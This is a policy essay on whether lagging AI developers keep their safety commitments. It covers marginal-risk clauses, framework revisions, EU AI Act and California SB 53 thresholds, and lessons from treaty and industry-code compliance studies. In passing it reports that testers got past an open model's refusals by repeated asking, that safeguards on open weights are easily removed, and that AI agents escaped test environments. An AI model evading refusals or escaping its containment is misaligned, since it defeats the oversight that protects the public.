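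According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia AI's platform tracks models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, for biological, chemical, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks. Such outside monitoring can compare developers on the same tests, but it doesn't replace testing whether a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

None of these government evaluations tested a model from Mistral, Cohere, Amazon or Microsoft, so the dates in the table for those companies are only calculations. The evaluators have concentrated on the strongest open models. That makes sense if the aim is to find the next dangerous model, but it means they have not measured how much slack slower companies have.

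### When a competitor's model excuses the follower

A lagging developer whose model reaches a threshold may not have to do what it promised, because some frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses. Under these clauses, the developer judges a model by how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already make possible. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implicit versions of these clauses in six companies' frameworks as of October 2025.

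| Company | What the company takes into account | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI | Another developer has released or developed a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards required |
| Google DeepMind | Similar models are publicly available with weaker security | Security level |
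| Meta | The catastrophe could happen without this particular model | Whether the model reaches the threshold |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | Whether the model reaches the threshold |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | Whether the model reaches the threshold |

The last column matters to outside observers. OpenAI has promised to say so publicly if it relaxes its safeguards under its clause. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model has reached the threshold. If the company decides that the model adds too little to what is already available, its duty never starts, so it has nothing to relax or announce. Amazon's wording is less clear than Microsoft's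 because its example of an existing tool is internet search. Williams and colleagues think the wording might also cover other AI models.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses can excuse a company only if another developer has already reached the threshold and failed to protect its model. An open-weight model counts as unprotected because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. A company eighteen months behind the frontier will often reach a threshold after the leading open models do, so it will probably be able to cite one.

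Companies have a serious argument for such clauses. Suppose that anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks. A second company with an equally capable model could spend months building safeguards, but an attacker blocked by them could use the first model instead. The safeguards would cost the company money, annoy legitimate customers with refusals and protect few people. Williams and colleagues accept that this reasoning is intuitive and consider measuring marginal risk sensible in general, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline.

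To rely on the argument, a company has to show that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues think companies will often get the first two wrong. Companies struggle to measure how dangerous even their own models are, and they know less about a competitor's unpublished protections. This objection is weaker when the competitor publishes its weights, since anyone can then test how dangerous the model is and how easily its safeguards can be removed.

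The total risk is harder to judge, even with an open model for comparison. A follower that removed the safeguards from its own popular chatbot could make an attack more likely, even if an equally capable open model was already available. An attacker may not know about the open model, or may be unable to run it, since a large open model needs expensive hardware while a hosted chatbot needs only a browser. He might also get further with both models than with either alone, if each is good at a different part of the job.

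Some other risks grow with every additional model or user. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, more people come to harm when a second company lowers its standards to match. Williams and colleagues also consider a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. If a second company releases an equally risky model, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%, assuming the risks are independent. The second company therefore can't justify its release by pointing out that the first model already exists.

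OpenAI tries to prevent a race to the bottom by promising to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". This promise constrains OpenAI substantially if the other developer protects its model fairly well. But if that developer has published its model's weights, almost any safeguard would be more protective, so the main limit on OpenAI would be its separate promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

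Standards can also slip gradually, through what Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies release models one after another, and each raises the total risk by 5% over the level just before, which it regards as small. Together they raise the risk by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A company would notice this if it measured the total against a fixed starting point, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology. Even with that baseline, OpenAI's marginal-risk clause can still lower the safeguards required once a model reaches the threshold.

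A company that relied on a competitor's carelessness might also be held liable in court. Williams and colleagues compare such a company to an asbestos mine owner who argues that a worker would have fallen ill anyway because other mines exposed him too. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold each owner liable. An AI company that had written down a risk, added safeguards and later removed them would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

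Williams and colleagues analyse what the clauses permit and do not report a case in which a company used one to lower its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both added biological safeguards in 2025 even though they had such a clause. But they were among the first developers to reach that point and had few competitors to cite as justification for using it. A follower would be more tempted to use the clause and would have more evidence to justify doing so.

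### Changing the framework before it binds

A company can also rewrite its framework before its model reaches a threshold, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they added marginal-risk clauses. Anthropic's original policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic introduced the broader clause in October 2024, seven months before it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but the company added one in April 2025, three months before it first treated a model as "High" in biology. Both companies made their promises more flexible before they had to keep them, though these dates don't show that either was preparing an excuse.

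More changes followed in 2026, including the weaker pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". It also notes that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, so other observers might judge the changes less harshly. Still, all four companies had models at or fairly near the frontier, where keeping a promise to pause is most likely to mean giving something up.

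OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework shortly before it announced that Astra had reached "Critical", which makes this the rewrite that came closest to the moment of decision. The new text will not necessarily be weaker, because a company that has just learned how its safeguards fail may have good reasons to tighten them.

Some revisions remove a condition that could excuse a developer from acting. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September, although the new version still says some measures are of limited use unless the whole field applies them.

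Lagging developers have more time than the leaders to make such changes. They can see which duties delayed a leader's release or put off its customers, and remove those duties from their own frameworks a year before the duties would apply. The Seoul text requires only that they explain the change publicly. The change would probably attract little attention while the company's models were still weak, because it would not affect any model on sale. Some lagging developers have little to revise. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for their safety frameworks, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-minus.

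A company may revise its framework early in good faith, for example because it drafted the framework in a hurry before the Paris summit and promised something that makes no technical sense. To tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or avoids a commitment, an outsider would have to compare the old and new texts and ask which models the company would have had to hold back under the old one.

### Why open weights leave less room for error

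A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still respond if it discovers after release that it underestimated the model. It can monitor what users ask, block dangerous requests, ban people who make them or withdraw the model. Anthropic relied partly on this kind of control when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. It could have removed those safeguards if later tests had shown they were unnecessary.

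A developer that publishes its weights permanently loses these options, as UK AISI explains. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. Even without such retraining, DeepSeek V4 Pro only occasionally refused the institute's testers, mostly on reverse-engineering tasks, and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

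The open models can also be much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the 32-step attack costs about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude, though DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't get as far in the attack.

Open weights have real benefits. UK AISI lists stability, low cost, safety research that requires access to the weights, and privacy, since a hospital or bank can run the model without sending data to the developer. Mistral told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open, independently scrutinised models are a check on a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

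This fairly describes Mistral's customers, but someone planning an attack would not build in controls, and independent scrutiny after the release comes too late to prevent it. An open-weight developer's promise to add safeguards at a threshold therefore offers little protection unless the developer tests the model before publishing it and is willing to keep the weights private.

Outside testers did report on Kimi K3 before the planned publication of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot made the model available and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights. Moonshot had four days to act on the results while it could still control who used the model.

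## Laws that apply by training compute and revenue

A law can impose duties even on a company like Moonshot, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a developer's duties depend mainly on how much compute it used to train a model, and in California also on its revenue. These duties apply even if no one has shown that the model is dangerous.

### The EU's line at 10^25 operations

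The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) per token of training text. Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time on 30 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on 45 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations and exceed it.

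Unlike the Seoul definition of a frontier model, the 10^25 threshold does not move when the leading models improve. But the Act's underlying definition of systemic risk is much closer to Seoul's, because it concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which explains how to comply with these duties, and they stress this point in a statement published with it. They assumed that the duties would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years.

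The experts therefore want the Commission to narrow the rules. It could raise the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Narrower rules would exempt many harmless models, but they could also exempt lagging developers just as their models reached the capabilities that had worried leading developers a year or two earlier.

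### What a company owes before its model is dangerous

The chapter belongs to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies can comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab 48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signing doesn't mean that either company has a model above the threshold, because the Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, also cover less powerful models.

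A signatory with a systemic-risk model must write a safety framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The framework must describe light tests at set points in a model's life and the safeguards that would follow at each level of risk. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. At least once a year, the company must review whether it has followed the framework, including any lapses and the reasons for them. These duties apply even to a company whose models are far below the next risk level.

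Measure 4.1 of the chapter requires a covered company to define thresholds, called risk tiers, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and large-scale manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. A covered company could not omit capability thresholds, as Cohere's published framework does, or leave out cyberattack, as Anthropic's policy did.

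Under the rule about an unreached tier, a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one. But the chapter doesn't limit the distance to the next tier. On an imaginary capability scale from 0 to 100, a company whose model scores 20 could put its next tier at 25 or at 95. It would have to justify the choice to the AI Office and include a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. These requirements go beyond the Seoul text, but the company still makes the first proposal.

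Before release, the company has to evaluate the model, eliciting its capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. The chapter considers 20 business days an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and it normally requires qualified outsiders to run evaluations as well. These duties would fill the largest gap in some lagging developers' public records. For example, if training Mistral Large 3 took more than 10^25 operations, Mistral's signature commits it to such tests, but the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of any.

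The company puts the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model is released. The company has to explain why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must also supply all the relevant test results, describe how it elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. That would be enough for an official to judge how far the model is from a threshold. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

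An exemption that will matter to many lagging developers frees a company from the chapter's security rules for any model less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights. The reasoning resembles that of a marginal-risk clause but is easier to defend here, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one he can download. The European Commission's text doesn't specify whether the model must be inferior in every field, which matters because a model that trails in general but is unusually good at virology would be worth protecting.

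### Models that resemble one already assessed

The Code has a version of G42's presumption that a model is safe if it scores below another safe model. A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it scores no higher than a reference model, apart from negligible or harmless differences, on light benchmarks of both general ability and that risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm, and know of no other reason to think it riskier than the reference model.

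The Code allows a much narrower choice of reference model than G42's rule does. The company must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company knows enough about its own models, but assumes this for other models only if the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Most companies will therefore compare a new model with one of their own.

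The hypothetical mid-range model described earlier is above the EU's compute threshold. Its biology score was low enough for G42's presumption, but under the Code it would also have to trail the outside model on general benchmarks. Its developer would probably know too little about a rival's closed model to use it as the outside model.

A signatory also gains less by qualifying than G42, which can skip in-depth testing. A signatory with a similarly safe model can skip the outside evaluations and, if the model qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. It still has to write a framework and a Model Report, and show in the report that the comparison holds. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

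One weakness is that any model on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as a reference, even if nobody tested it for dangerous capabilities, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company is less likely to find such grounds if it hasn't looked for them. This favours lagging developers with old, untested models, but only when their new models are hardly more capable than the reference model.

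### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of it, compared with at most 3% for a company above €500 million. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

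The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The date was 24 August according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

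Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission has not named them. Arab 48 also says the thirty-odd companies' replies were about safety and security, which doesn't fit Mondaq's more detailed account. Lagging developers are more likely to be in the larger group, so if Mondaq is right, many of them may have had to answer questions about copyright but none about weapons.

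The next step concerned only leading developers. On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. The requests were still the main enforcement news on 24 November, when Risto Uuk summarised developments in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

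The AI Office may not have enough staff to look much further. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small office has good reason to start with companies whose models have already attacked someone, but a lagging developer could then go years without anyone reading its Model Report closely.

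### California, New York and Illinois

California's line is ten times higher than the EU's. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and similar work, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page explains. A developer of such a model counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, this produces three levels of duty:

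- A developer with no model above 10^26 operations owes nothing under the section, however large its revenue.
- A developer with such a model but lower revenue must publish a short report when it releases the model, giving details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It doesn't have to report a risk assessment.
- A large developer must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and summarise its risk assessments and their results for each new model.

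A neighbouring section of the code makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, and California (2025) also makes the developer liable for failing to publish the required documents. The developer must not make materially false statements about its compliance either. These are serious additions to the Seoul commitments, which carry no penalty. But the law requires each company to define its own thresholds and does not specify how high they should be, so a company that fears being held to an ambitious promise may promise less.

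The company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it, so in principle it could relax a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change later. But it would have to publish the summary of its risk assessment with the release, which might reveal the change.

The law is stricter about competitors' models than some company frameworks, whose marginal-risk clauses treat a competitor's open-weight model as part of the baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. A company can therefore discount what anyone could find in a textbook or through a search engine, but not what they could get from a rival's chatbot.

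New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had run the tests it promised, even in a year when none of its models came near a threshold.

### Which lagging developers the tests reach

The table applies the EU's and California's tests to five lagging developers. "Unconfirmed" means the answer depends on the company's own compute or revenue figures, so an outside estimate would not settle it.

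| Company | A model above 10^25 operations (EU) | A model above 10^26 operations (California) | Revenue above $500 million (California) | Duties in California if it passes 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Framework and risk summaries |
| Microsoft | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | Framework and risk summaries |
| Mistral | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Short report, or more if revenue is high enough |
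| Cohere | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Short report, or more if revenue is high enough |
| Z.ai | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Short report, or more if revenue is high enough |

Amazon and Microsoft earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so only the computing test is in doubt for them. For the other three, both tests matter. Outsiders can't easily tell which developers the law covers, a problem California's legislature seems to have anticipated. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

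The same review could exempt lagging developers from the law. The department's task is to keep the terms "frontier model" and "frontier developer" applying to models and companies at the frontier. If it recommends a higher compute threshold whenever the leaders use more compute, a company that stays behind may never reach it.

### Why computing is a rough guide to danger

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which helps followers most. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, and a leader first reaches a dangerous capability with 10^26 operations, a follower eighteen months behind would need 10^26 / 3^1.5, or about 1.9 × 10^25. That is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. A follower three years behind would need about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both, for a model just as dangerous as the leader's. The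 rate is illustrative, but any steady decline would eventually bring the compute needed below both thresholds.

Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the "teacher", and the small model picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. If a company spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a teacher and 5 × 10^24 on the small model, the small model is above or below both thresholds depending on whether the teacher's compute counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting it, as the European Commission has also proposed, and warns that narrower counting would let developers leave much of their work out of the total.

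But the same paper would exclude openly available resources, so a company that used somebody else's open-weight model as its teacher might have to count only its own 5 × 10^24 operations. One practical reason for the exclusion is that a company may not know how much computing went into a model it downloaded. However, copying from the best open model is an obvious way for a lagging developer to catch up, and the developer could do so without coming near either threshold.

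Laws based on training compute also often cover models that pose little danger. A company can spend more than 10^25 operations on a mediocre model and then owe the EU a full set of evaluations showing that it is harmless. Those evaluations would help show whether lagging developers keep their promises, because they would supply the measurements of slack that many of these developers have not published. But the company bears the cost even if its model threatens nobody.

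### Whether to exempt small companies

The usual argument for exempting small companies is that compliance costs roughly the same whatever a company's size. If testing and reporting cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 25% for one earning $20 million. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that such burdens make it harder for small companies to compete with large ones. It considers thresholds based on training cost or compute unlikely to protect start-ups, and prefers thresholds based on revenue.

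The firm has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the argument about fixed costs is sound. It gives much weaker support to the idea that small companies' models are safe. Revenue measures what a company can afford, and a start-up with few customers can still publish weights that anyone can download. Under SB 53, such a company would owe only the short report, even if its model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and was as capable of cyberattacks as the leading models.

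The EU's Code more sensibly simplifies the duties of small companies without removing them. These companies still have to test the model, but they can put less detail in their Model Reports, make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, proposes instead that duties depend mainly on the developer rather than the individual model, with a trigger such as total annual spending on AI research or computing. This would cover a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year but sells almost nothing, and so counts as small under SB 53's revenue test. It would not cover a low-spending follower that distilled a dangerous model for a few million dollars.

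## What studies of treaties and industry codes found about easy compliance

A promise or a law changes a company's behavior only if the company would otherwise have acted differently. Political scientists debated whether treaties change behavior, and management scholars debated the same question about industry codes, long before anyone wrote an AI safety framework. They could test it using years of records on governments and firms that could have broken their commitments.

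### Treaties that ask for little

By the early 1990s, several scholars had noticed that governments usually kept their treaties, although hardly anyone punished those that didn't. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and others concluded that most breaches were unintentional and happened because a treaty was ambiguous, a government lacked the means to carry it out, or the economy changed in ways nobody could control. They saw little use for sanctions and recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness.

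Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call these scholars the "managerial school". They agree with this school that compliance is high but dispute its conclusions. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts few mistakes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn. Governments also choose their treaties, and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that the treaties require little of them.

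Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggest estimating it from the situation when the treaty was signed or from the trend in earlier years. The two estimates can differ a lot. Suppose a country's tariffs stand at 30% and have been falling by two points a year, and a treaty requires 20% in five years' time. The treaty has a depth of ten points compared with the tariff at signing, but none compared with the trend, because tariffs would have reached 20% by then anyway.

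By this measure, several well-known treaties were shallow. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Countries had made most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol before they ratified it. In contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded a great deal, and countries broke it often. It allowed aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to weigh up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones weighed nearly 36,000.

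Deeper treaties are harder to sustain because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Good compliance with a 5% cut would therefore be a poor guide to how the countries would behave under a treaty requiring a 30% cut.

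The measure is crude, as Downs and colleagues admit. The later START treaty cut nuclear warheads by 40%, which looks deep, but the Soviet Union, which would otherwise have built more, was collapsing anyway. They also picked their cases as counterexamples to the managerial school, so the cases don't show how common shallow treaties are. They don't object to shallow treaties, only to using compliance with them to predict how governments would treat deep ones. It would be the same mistake to use a lagging developer's clean record to predict what it would do once its commitments required real sacrifices.

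The depth of a promise, meaning how much it requires a developer to change its behavior, depends on who makes it as well as on what it says. A duty to hold back a dangerous model can require a lot of a leading developer but, for now, nothing of one two years behind.

### Whether signing changes what governments do

A dispute over one rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how hard it is to measure how much a promise changes behavior. Members that accept Article VIII of the Fund's treaty agree not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as buying foreign currency to pay for imports. A government short of foreign currency may be tempted to restrict them anyway. Each member decides when to accept the article and cannot formally withdraw later. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose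 restrictions than comparable non-signatories.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76%. But among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed. The Fund usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had lifted most or all of its restrictions.

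Simmons had allowed for measurable influences, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. Von Stein worried about unmeasurable ones, above all a government's commitment to open markets, which would make it more likely both to sign and to comply. Her model has one equation for signing and one each for restrictions among signatories and non-signatories. She then checks whether the parts that the equations can't explain are related. If countries that are unexpectedly likely to sign are also unexpectedly unlikely to impose restrictions, she attributes that compliance to a hidden cause rather than the treaty.

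Von Stein found such a pattern among signatories. After correcting for it, she estimated that signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that. Depending on the year, between 31% and 95% of the effect found by the usual method came from selection. She concluded that Article VIII worked mainly by screening who joined, because qualifying was demanding enough to keep out governments that were unlikely to comply.

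Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, the governments that sign will mostly be those that expect to keep it, and the same consequences give them a reason to keep it when they are later tempted to break it. They also argued that a government may lift restrictions early because it plans to sign, so the treaty may have caused some of the change that came before signing. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, partly because countries became more likely to impose restrictions again after the year they signed.

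They also criticised her statistics. Her correction for hidden causes depends on an assumption about how those causes are distributed, which nobody can check directly, and one variable in the signing equation predicted the outcome so well that the estimates were unreliable. The estimated effect in the first year without restrictions was 13 points with the correction and 16 when they reran the model without it. Selection therefore explained only about three of the 14 points between the corrected estimate and Simmons's 27. Most of the rest came from other modelling choices, such as how to account for the time since a country last had restrictions.

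Simmons and Hopkins preferred to compare each signatory with a similar country that hadn't signed. They started with 66 signatories that had data for the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. They looked for matches among 1,634 six-year periods in which countries did not sign. A match had to have the same average record of restrictions in the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. To allow for political will, they used observable signs of it, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade agreement. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

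Matching assumes that no important hidden differences remain, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. Von Stein's method allows for hidden differences but needs strong assumptions about their form. The two sides still disagree about which problem is smaller and whether the effect lasts, but their estimates are closer than the argument suggests. Von Stein's estimate of 13 points falls well within Simmons and Hopkins's interval, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Both are far below the raw difference of 50 points between signatories and non-signatories.

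### Kyoto targets that some countries had already met

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, and its first period ran from 2008 to 2012. Morel and Shishlov (2014) calculated that the 36 participating countries had together promised to cut emissions by 4% from 1990 levels and had cut them by 24%.

Much of that cut had little to do with the treaty. Emissions fell because heavy industry collapsed along with the Soviet bloc. But the targets used 1990 as the base year, which left countries such as Russia and Ukraine with far more emission allowances than they needed, a surplus critics called "hot air".

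*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016), a peer-reviewed study based on the final data, found that only nine of the 36 countries emitted more than their targets allowed. Those nine complied by using credits or allowances from elsewhere, as the treaty permitted. As a group, the countries beat their combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, of which the study attributes 2.2 billion to hot air. Without hot air, they would have beaten it by only about 0.2 billion tonnes a year. The study also estimates that the margin would have been 1 billion tonnes smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. By simple addition, the group would have missed its target if both countries had taken part and there had been no hot air.

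According to Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol*, countries ended the period with more than 13 billion unused allowances, each covering one tonne of emissions, and Russia held about 5.8 billion of them. The headline conflicts with Shishlov and colleagues' finding that every country eventually complied, but their data are later, so Ukraine may have resolved the problem by then.

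Two invented countries show why meeting a target and changing course are different things:

| | Country with a collapsed economy | Country with a growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 | 100 | 100 |
| Promised level | 100 | 92 |
| Expected level without the promise | 62 | 108 |
| Actual level | 62 | 95 |
| Result against the target | 38 below | 3 above |
| Reduction due to the promise | 0 | 13 |

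The first country met its target without doing anything to reach it. Only the second reduced its emissions because of its promise, but it missed its target at home and has to buy three units, perhaps from the first. A lagging developer that has never built a dangerous model is in the first country's position.

The "expected level without the promise" is hard to establish in practice, but countries outside the treaty offer some evidence. AirClim (2025), an environmental campaign group, notes that Russia, Ukraine and Belarus stayed out of Kyoto's second period and still had emissions far below their 1990 levels. This supports the view that the promise explains little of their decline. AirClim also notes that the countries that joined the second period cut their emissions more than other industrialised countries. The treaty might have caused this, but countries already inclined to cut emissions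 were also more likely to stay in it.

### Chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care

The closest precedent for the AI commitments comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later, the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning.

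The codes specified procedures and left each company to set its own targets, much as the Seoul commitments let developers choose their own thresholds. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the association's members became cleaner faster than other chemical companies. The comparison was possible because American law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals whether or not their owners belonged to the association. The data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, owned by about 1,500 companies, of which between 130 and 160 were members.

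To compare very different factories, they first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each factory by how far it was above or below that level. They averaged these scores across each company's factories, giving larger ones more weight, to see whether the company was unusually dirty for its line of business.

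Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. This was the opposite of the IMF case, where the governments that signed were those that already complied. Comparing members' and non-members' emissions at a single date would have made the program look harmful even if it had no effect, so King and Lenox compared how much each company improved from year to year.

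The study found no evidence that membership helped. In its main models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for permanent differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed it.

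The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Looking only at members could have led someone to credit the programme with a decline that was also happening among non-members. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their earlier rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies that hadn't joined and pushed them to improve. If so, comparing members with non-members underestimates the programme's benefits, because non-members would have improved less without it.

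Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study didn't measure worker accidents or how companies supervised their suppliers, where the codes might have done more good.

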